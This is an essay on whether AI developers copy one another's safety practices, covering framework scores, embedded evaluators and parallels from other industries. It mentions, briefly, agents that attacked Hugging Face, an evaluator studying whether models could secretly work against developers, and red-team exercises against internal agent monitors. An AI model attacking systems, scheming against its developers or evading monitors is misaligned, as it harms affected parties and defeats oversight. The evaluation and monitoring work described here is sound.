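*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gives quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

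They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that had adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 28% | 17% |
| Overall | 51% | 18% |

The companies have not readily copied each other's best commitments, which would have brought most of them near the ceiling score. The typical company has about a third of that score, and even Anthropic has only two-thirds. The gap is widest in governance, where copying should be easiest. Appointing an executive responsible for risk requires no scientific breakthrough or trade secret, yet only Anthropic documented such a position. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

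The ceiling probably overstates how much there was to copy, because it takes the highest of twelve scores on each criterion and so favors scores that were too generous. The study also graded what companies wrote rather than what they did. But scoring errors do not easily explain why every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, or why most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company that writes its policy this way can adopt the form of Anthropic's if-then rule without accepting its main constraint.

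In the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. xAI received a D, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so the law is again a plausible common cause. xAI's adoption is close to nominal, since according to the institute the company has no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

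### Safeguards against biological misuse

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, treated it as having High capability in biology, and activated the safeguards its framework required. In August, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

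Imitation could explain this sequence, but so could the three companies' models being a few months apart. When developers use similar tests, a company two months behind will find that its model is dangerous about two months later, even if it ignores its rival.

The tests were similar. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that companies relied heavily on a few public benchmarks. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. When models began to do well on such tests, every leading company had a reason to act.

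Before it applied safeguards, OpenAI had already reported that its deep research tool, launched three months before Opus 4, was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. Anthropic's decision is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason for OpenAI's.

Government testers may have helped good methods spread between developers. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how OpenAI worked with the American and British institutes to attack its own safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI says such collaborations raise standards across the industry. Testers who examine several companies' safeguards can recognize a weakness they have seen before, although confidentiality limits what they can share.

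The evidence on xAI and Meta is weaker. xAI's framework covers the misuse of its models for biological and chemical weapons and sets numerical thresholds. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the company a D− for risk assessment, a category that covers testing for dangerous capabilities. Meta pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems, and by mid-2026 these rewards covered catastrophic risks. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include similar rewards, but Meta may not have adopted the practice from Anthropic, because the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 also included them.

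Anthropic probably had its clearest influence on rivals by running its filters on a popular commercial product at a cost it considered reasonable, which made it harder for another company to argue that such safeguards would ruin a product. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that once one company has made a written commitment, others can less easily call it impractical.

### Evaluators inside the companies

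Outside testing was common long before AI developers let evaluators work on-site. OpenAI had supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and in May 2026 it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which gives advice on such tests. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate on-site. The investigators initially had two days and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

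In September, Amodei made the much broader promise that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would be able to verify whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic made this commitment unilaterally and called on governments to require it of other companies.

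Altman promptly promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is the best evidence of imitation in the four cases, because his pledge repeated the unusual detail of employee-like access, and Mowshowitz describes it as a response to Anthropic's. Altman also said that pacing AI development had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Hugging Face attack can therefore explain why both companies wanted to act, but it doesn't explain as well why they promised the same thing.

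OpenAI may have influenced Amodei in turn. It had let investigators in before he published his essay, and he cited METR's account of their findings as a reason for his proposal. Musk, whose company xAI had made no such pledge, replied only, "Dario is right" (Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

### The White House accord

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of oversight, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains:

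- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator; and
- a committee of independent directors that receives reports from the internal and outside reviewers.

The accord isn't legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as inviting companies to press ahead and police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord provides no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, although both companies have safety frameworks.

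The accord makes it harder to tell why a company later adopted a safety practice. A company that brought in an outside evaluator after September 29 might have been following Anthropic, keeping its promise to the White House, or both. The details of each arrangement are therefore better evidence of its origin than the fact that it exists.

### Two versions of the same promise

Reuters reported that by October 15, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing what was removed.

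Anthropic doesn't give every evaluator these terms. It has three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to anyone serving as an evaluator while doing other significant business with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

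OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. Their terms are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to freely |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study is not yet settled |
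| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows that access to information doesn't always include the right to publish it. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

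None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz sees it as a larger omission that none of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI said the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

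OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such evaluations, which it expects to deepen. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. That is a fair defense of a pilot program, and the four organizations are doing useful work. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord when it announced them, and the accord never required employee-level access. Anthropic's promise spread to OpenAI within days, but its most demanding feature still hadn't spread two months later.

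METR seems to have carried one safety practice from Anthropic to OpenAI. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October, METR reported the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. An evaluator that works with several companies can offer each of them a practice it has already tried elsewhere, so the practice can spread without any company knowingly imitating a rival.

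### Risk Reports and roadmaps

Anthropic's Risk Reports grew out of a pilot in the summer of 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR reviewed the pilot using internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It has since reviewed parts of the February and August 2026 reports.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has published reports of this kind, and Google sometimes has. He values them because they often contain things embarrassing to the company or alarming to everyone else. OpenAI also writes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Anthropic's August report contains an argument of this type about misaligned models. However, safety cases are older than either company, and regulators in California and Europe now give every large developer a reason to document its risks.

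Mowshowitz doubts that a legal duty to publish such reports would achieve much by itself, because a company like xAI or Meta could satisfy it without revealing anything important, and so adopt the practice in name only. He would want an independent party to decide what a report must contain and whether it is good enough.

METR got around part of this problem by writing the report itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review confidential evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company also received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR published. Meta's participation is notable because it is seldom the first to adopt a safety practice.

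The Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's list of dated goals with an archive of missed deadlines, has had less visible influence. No other leading developer has a well-known equivalent. The roadmap is less than a year old, so rivals may yet copy it. But copying it is unattractive, because it would give critics a list of failures and bring a company few benefits that it couldn't get by simply announcing its achievements.

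### Recruits, customers, journalists and regulators

Amodei's main evidence for a "race to the top" is that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, and a rival that hears the same reason from several of them learns how it could recruit better. This mechanism would also explain why OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic for these researchers, were the first to publish frameworks of their own.

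But the account comes from the head of the company that benefits from it, and he refers to the practice only as "X". He says rivals became much more interested in X, which doesn't mean they adopted it. Testing the claim would require knowing which practices recruits mentioned, when they mentioned them, and what the rival did next.

Mowshowitz adds that a candidate may praise X to fit in at Anthropic, which would make the rival overestimate X's importance. That could still lead to a good result, but the influence would be fragile, because the rival could quietly drop X if it later learned that few people had turned the company down over it.

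Recruitment is also likely to favor practices that candidates can see. A researcher choosing between two jobs can compare the companies' published policies more easily than how well they protect their model weights. Competition for staff hasn't improved safety practices at every developer. xAI hires in the same market, yet its overall grade from the Future of Life Institute fell from a D to an F in 2026, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

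Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, but gives no examples. On evaluators' access, the press had some power because Altman had made a specific pledge. Reporters and former employees could show that the terms of OpenAI's agreements differed from the "employee-like access" he had promised. This would have been much harder if he had promised only to welcome outside scrutiny. Even so, two weeks of criticism led to assurances about the future but no new terms.

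Regulators have probably spread safety practices to the most developers. California requires large developers to publish frameworks with thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories of the European Code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. These rules resemble the frameworks that companies had written voluntarily, but they also apply to developers that would not have imitated Anthropic. Later frameworks are therefore weaker evidence of a race to the top, because companies may have written them to comply with the rules rather than to compete on safety.

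### The spread of weaker promises and faster development

If the timing of adoption is enough to show that good practices spread between developers, it also shows that bad ones do. Anthropic broadened its exception for careless competitors in October 2024, and Google, Meta and OpenAI all added provisions about rivals to their own frameworks the next year. The wording of these provisions differs, so the companies may have reached the same idea separately, under the same commercial pressure. But their frameworks as a whole differ just as much, and people readily attribute those to Anthropic's influence.

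According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. Reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks in general. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's head had also expressed support for one. All three wanted other developers to pause at the same time, and none offered to pause first.

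The same four companies once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. These reversals also have an obvious common cause, since governments were offering contracts to all four.

Weaker promises ought to spread between AI developers more easily than stronger ones, because a company has to pay for any safeguard it copies from a rival. Copying a rival's exception saves money, and the company can point to the rival if anyone complains. These incentives work against a race to the top, in which developers compete to adopt stronger safeguards.

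A leading developer may also push its rivals to develop AI faster, as both Amodei and Mowshowitz recognize. This would happen through the same channels that Amodei relies on to spread safety practices: researchers want to work on the best models, customers buy them, and rivals study what the leader publishes.

As a rough calculation, suppose a company's presence at the frontier brings dangerous capabilities forward by six months, and researchers would have reduced the remaining risk by 2 percent in each of those months. Together, the lost months would have reduced the risk by about 11 percent (1 − 0.98⁶). The safeguards the company adds, both in its own models and in those of developers that imitate it, must reduce the risk by more than that for its presence to do any net good. If its presence speeds things up by only one month, the threshold is 2 percent.

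Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has spread safety practices or how much it has sped up AI development. The evidence that rivals imitate it is mostly frameworks that a summit or a law can explain and a pledge about evaluators that OpenAI has only partly carried out. Amodei's strategy could still be sound if close rivals such as OpenAI and Google would have moved almost as fast without Anthropic. But the argument that rivals hardly notice whether Anthropic races is hard to reconcile with the claim that they watch it closely enough to copy its safeguards.

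## Evidence from other industries and from experiments

AI developers have had safety frameworks only since 2023, and it is hard to tell how far good practices have spread among them. Some other industries have relied on voluntary safety programs for decades, long enough for researchers to compare companies that joined with companies that didn't.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public turned against chemical companies, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish between them. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow more than 100 management practices on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbors.

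Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, much as AI developers do, and no outsider had to check the assessments. The association could expel a member that ignored the program, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the toxic emissions reports that US law requires, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected from a facility of its size in the same line of business.

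Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, but also dirtier than others in their line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. In some comparisons they appeared to improve more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics.

Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully have reported great progress. King and Lenox could tell that members did no better than non-members only because the law required non-members to report their emissions too. They acknowledge that the program may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies outside it.

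Later research on pollution was less favorable to the program. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the program.

The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 serious accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69 percent. This figure depends heavily on the statistical correction. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 against 1.12, and the economists inferred that members' plants would have had about 4.3 without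 the program. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the program, estimated a reduction of only 0.66.

If both results are right, the likely reason is that members gained more from preventing accidents than from cutting pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and that managers can achieve much of the improvement by paying more attention. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment and may bring the company no profit. AI developers, too, probably gain most from preventing visible failures.

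### What the program did for the industry's reputation

Responsible Care seems to have protected chemical companies' reputations even though it didn't reduce their pollution. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and measured how other chemical companies' share prices moved in the five days after each one. Before Bhopal, a typical accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. The loss rose to about 1.1 percent after Bhopal and became negligible once the program began.

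The improvement came mainly when the accident happened at a member's plant. Barnett and King think this was because members had opened their plants to visitors and coordinated their response to emergencies, so that an accident no longer seemed to reveal hidden dangers everywhere. This benefits the public if the reassurance is accurate. But a program that calms the public without reducing the danger removes some of the pressure that led companies to create it. An AI industry code could have the same effect, especially because outsiders have no equivalent of the emissions reports to check it against.

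From 2005 the program required third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data from 821 plants and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents either, though serious accidents are rare enough that a modest effect would be easy to miss.

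These results are a reason not to expect too much from outside evaluators alone. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King names impartial checks as one feature of effective programs, but he also thinks these programs need outside pressure from campaigning organizations or the threat of regulation. METR's staff at Anthropic can report that the company has broken a promise, but someone else has to impose consequences for it.

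### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. That December, the US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards above the legal minimum and inspect every plant against them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in 2011, while considering whether oil companies could copy them.

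INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other utilities, studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site. The institute graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. At a larger dinner, the institute congratulated only the plants with a 1.

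Besides embarrassment, badly rated plants faced higher premiums from the industry's mutual insurer, which could see the grades. INPO also reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. In the 1980s, INPO's inspectors found pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. When the owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, it kept pressing, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

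The utilities accepted this treatment because they expected to suffer for one another's mistakes, as the title of Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests. The law now requires them to share some of this risk. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, if an accident anywhere in the country causes more damage than the plant's own $500 million of insurance can cover, the operators of all 95 participating reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with four reactors could owe about $632 million for an accident at another company's plant.

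American reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, and workers' exposure to radiation is near its lowest level ever. INPO probably contributed, but because every nuclear utility joined, researchers can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The NRC was also inspecting the same plants throughout, which makes INPO's effect harder to isolate.

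Despite this record, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers, Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. An adviser to one of the others thought it was too early to commit because the NRC hadn't settled its own rules for small reactors.

Like the utilities, frontier AI developers are few enough that their chief executives could meet in one room. They could also lend one another inspectors, and METR already works inside more than one of them. But King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point out that regulation limited competition between the utilities, so a utility lost little by helping another improve. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. The BP commission worried that trade secrets and antitrust law would be obstacles even for oil companies.

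Shared fate is also weaker in AI than in nuclear power. An accident at one reactor can stop the construction of others for decades, whereas customers who lose faith in one chatbot can switch to a rival's, so the rival may profit from the failure. A catastrophe would probably hurt every developer, but the smaller failures that come first may not. In the United States, AI developers also have no mutual insurer that charges more for bad grades and no licensing agency like the NRC to back their voluntary promises. Congress could create both before AI has an accident like Three Mile Island.

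### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The screening of gene synthesis orders is a closer parallel to misuse filters. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to do both. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

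The members' 80 percent share of capacity would give 80 percent protection only if refused customers gave up. Suppose every member catches every dangerous order, and a malicious customer chooses suppliers at random in proportion to their capacity. The first order fails 80 percent of the time, but three orders all fail only about 51 percent of the time (0.8³). A customer who knows which companies don't screen needs only one attempt. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA are another gap, much as open-weight models are for AI.

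Competing DNA synthesis companies have screened orders for years without a general legal duty to do so, which suggests that companies can bear the cost of a voluntary safeguard. Coverage is incomplete, however, and a determined attacker can go to companies outside the program. Screening is also harder for AI developers, because a DNA company can compare an order with known pathogens, while a dangerous conversation with a model may not resemble anything on a list.

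### When one country cuts emissions alone

In all these industries, the worry is that others will do less when one company does more. In *Global environmental problems* (1991), the economist Michael Hoel modeled when this happens between countries. In his model, one country cuts its emissions further than its own interest requires. The other country then suffers less from pollution, so it gains less from cutting its own emissions and cuts them less. Total emissions therefore fall by less than the first country's extra cut. If the two countries go on to negotiate, total emissions may even end up higher than if the first had made no extra cut.

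For example, suppose two countries each gain 24*A* − *A*²/2 from combined cuts of *A* units, and each pays *a*² for its own cut of *a* units. A selfish country keeps cutting until its benefit from one more unit, 24 − *A*, equals the cost of that unit, 2*a*.

| | First country's cut | Second country's cut | Total cut | First country's payoff | Second country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6 | 6 | 12 | 180 | 180 |
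| First pledges 9 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 157 | 213 |
| Both agree on 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 192 | 192 |

The first country's three extra units reduce pollution by only two units, because the second country cuts one unit less. The pledge also makes an agreement harder to reach. Without it, each country would gain 12 if both agreed to cut 8 units. After it, the second country already gets 213 and has no reason to accept the 192 it would get under that agreement. The first country would have to pay it at least 21 to agree, which would leave the first with no more than 171. If they can't settle on a payment or an unequal division of the cuts, the total cut stays at 14 units instead of reaching 16.

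*Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) separates three effects of a unilateral emissions cut on other countries: free riding, carbon leakage (polluting production moving abroad), and changes in income that affect how much a country will spend on the environment. Together, these effects can lead another country to make cuts of its own. A unilateral cut may also convince other countries that emissions do more damage than they had thought.

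The kind of free riding Hoel describes is probably a minor problem for most AI safeguards. It arises because one country's effort makes another's less valuable. In the earlier examples, one developer's work on preventing accidents hardly changed the value of the others' work, and one company's investment in weight security made the others' investments more valuable.

The bargaining problem applies better to AI developers. A developer that has irrevocably promised a long pause has nothing left to offer its rivals in return for pausing too. This is a good argument for making the most burdensome commitments conditional on what rivals do, but a weak one against unconditional commitments to easy safeguards, which a developer is unlikely to use as bargaining chips.

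### Leading by example in the laboratory

Hoel's second country cares only about its own costs and benefits. People in experiments are often more generous, as long as others are too. In a typical public-goods game, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 tokens on each one, but the group as a whole gains 0.6.

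Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, asked players how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. About half gave more when the others did, and about a third were free riders.

A leader who contributes first and publicly can take advantage of this. The leader breaks even on an extra token if the three followers add 1.5 tokens between them, because 2.5 tokens in the pot return one token to each player. If half of followers match the leader fully and the rest ignore the example, the leader breaks even on average. If followers contribute less than that, the leader loses money. Everyone gets the same return from the pot, so a leader who gives more than the followers always earns less than they do.

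Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by Example With and Without Exclusion Power in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, found that groups contributed more when one member went first, and more still when that leader could exclude others from the group. When groups had to choose whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to appoint one, although groups with leaders did much better.

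The influence of a good example can also fade. *Leaders as Role Models and "Belief Managers" in Social Dilemmas* (Gächter and Renner, 2018) found that leaders strongly influenced what followers expected and gave at first. In later rounds, followers paid more attention to what other followers had done, and a leader could hardly repair a bad start.

A leading AI developer has only two close rivals, so in the same game each rival would have to give 0.75 tokens for every token the leader gave, instead of 0.5. Companies also answer to shareholders and may be less generous than volunteers playing for small sums. Exclusion is harder too, because no developer can stop a careless rival from benefiting from a safer world. A developer could withhold narrower benefits, such as shared security research or warnings about new jailbreaks, but that might make the rival's models more dangerous.

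### "I will if you will"

Conditional cooperators need assurance that others will contribute, and a matching pledge can provide it. In the game above, a player who gives one token alone loses 0.6. If all four players bind themselves to give one token each, every player receives 1.6, for a net gain of 0.6. Even a selfish player would therefore accept the joint pledge, despite refusing to contribute alone.

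In *Price Carbon: I Will If You Will*, MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) proposed that countries negotiate a single minimum price for carbon emissions that would apply to all of them. A country that argued for a higher price would be asking the others to pay it as well. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, each country chooses its own target, and a country that chooses an ambitious one can't count on anything in return.

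In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) ran an experiment in which people negotiated over a public good. The players differed in what they stood to gain and lose, and nobody had to take part. Negotiating one common commitment produced more cooperation than letting each player choose a separate one or tailoring commitments to each player's circumstances. This held with or without enforcement, though enforcement helped.

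AI developers could use the same method for any safeguard they can express as a single number. A good candidate is a waiting period before using a new model to help build its successor, for which Amodei has already suggested 60 to 90 days. The method would work badly for a pledge to have "adequate" safeguards, since each company could define "adequate" differently.

The experiments don't settle whether a developer that is behind would join. Players in Schmidt and Ockenfels's game divided the cost of something that benefited them all, whereas such a developer may prefer to race. Outsiders would also find a waiting period inside an AI company harder to check than a carbon tax.

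## Conditions under which all developers adopt a safeguard

Even if every frontier developer agreed on the length of a waiting period, the agreement could fail because one company suspected its rivals of cheating or its lawyers warned that the agreement was illegal. Six conditions make it more likely that all developers adopt a safeguard and keep it. A long pause probably needs all six, though a cheap filter can spread without most of them.

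### The six conditions

A safeguard is easiest to adopt when it is cheap once someone has built it. Misuse filters come closest to meeting this condition, since Anthropic has run them on a popular product at a reasonable cost and other companies can copy published designs. A slowdown doesn't get easier after one company has done it, because the main burden is lost time, which each company that slows down has to bear itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost".

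It also helps if developers can check on each other. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying promises about pace. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably see, for example, whether a new model had started work on its successor before its waiting period ended. But developers can trust an agreement only as far as they can check its least inspected member, and OpenAI's evaluators have much narrower access. OpenAI complains that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

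An agreement is more likely if it has to include only a few developers. Three companies lead the field, though Alberto counts only two in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and doubts that anyone else will catch Anthropic and OpenAI. As with weight security, each additional developer makes it less likely that all of them will comply, and the number an agreement has to include could easily grow. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, so it proposed reviewing the criteria in its June 2026 framework for federal legislation at least once a year, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

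An agreement to pause needs to include the companies just behind the leaders, because they gain most from a pause that doesn't bind them. Meta and xAI both signed the White House accord, so American laggards will join at least some agreements. But the accord required little of them, and no Chinese developer signed it. In the catch-up game described earlier, the laggard would refuse any agreement that kept it in second place.

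Someone must be able to punish a developer that breaks the rules. California can already fine large developers for violating their own frameworks. Without government enforcement, the main penalty is that the other companies start racing again. That threat may still deter cheating, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but carrying it out would expose the public to the harm that the agreement was meant to prevent.

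Competition law has to allow the agreement as well. American companies can already warn each other about attackers' methods, but an agreement to slow down is legally much riskier. Inspections and penalties make such an agreement more likely to hold but also make it look more like a cartel.

### Pledges that take effect only when others join

An assurance contract is a promise that binds its signatories only once enough parties have signed. If too few sign, it lapses.

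Between two developers, an assurance contract works like the binding matching pledge described earlier. A developer that signs can't end up careful alone, so it has reason to sign even if it thinks its rival is unlikely to join. The contract would therefore succeed in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, but the laggard in the catch-up game would refuse to sign.

The number of signatures a contract requires strongly affects whether companies have a reason to sign. In the earlier example of theft by a state, strong security at two of three companies cut the risk by about 33 percentage points, and at all three by about 73. Suppose this security costs each company $100 million, and each values a one-point reduction in risk at $2 million. If the contract took effect with two signatures, each signatory would pay $100 million for a benefit of $66 million, and the third company would get the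 same benefit without paying. If it required all three, each would pay $100 million for a benefit of $146 million. Every company would then have a reason to sign, but any one of them could block the deal by refusing.

Anthropic came close to offering a contract of this kind in June 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an Anthropic Institute essay on recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing their own successors). Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. It added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

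Anthropic didn't supply those terms, so no rival could accept the offer. It also didn't say how many developers would have to join. It wanted more than one country involved, which suggests that American companies alone would not be enough and makes the condition much harder to meet. Anthropic wrote "we expect", so the statement is a forecast rather than a promise.

The blogger Scott Alexander wants AI leaders to say explicitly what they think of a conditional pause, and Mowshowitz has pressed Amodei to do so. If Amodei answered clearly, other companies would know whether Anthropic objects to a pause because rivals might not join or because it doesn't want one at all.

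In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, but did not make each laboratory's pause conditional on the others joining. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. A conditional pledge addresses that worry, but a chief executive can make one without giving anything up and then argue indefinitely about whether every relevant party has joined.

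### Industry bodies and antitrust law

An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum is an obvious candidate to write the terms of a joint commitment. It already publishes reports on mitigations, and it could turn one company's filter design or test into a common standard. The leading companies also talk directly. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reported that the talks appeared to be about safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow down.

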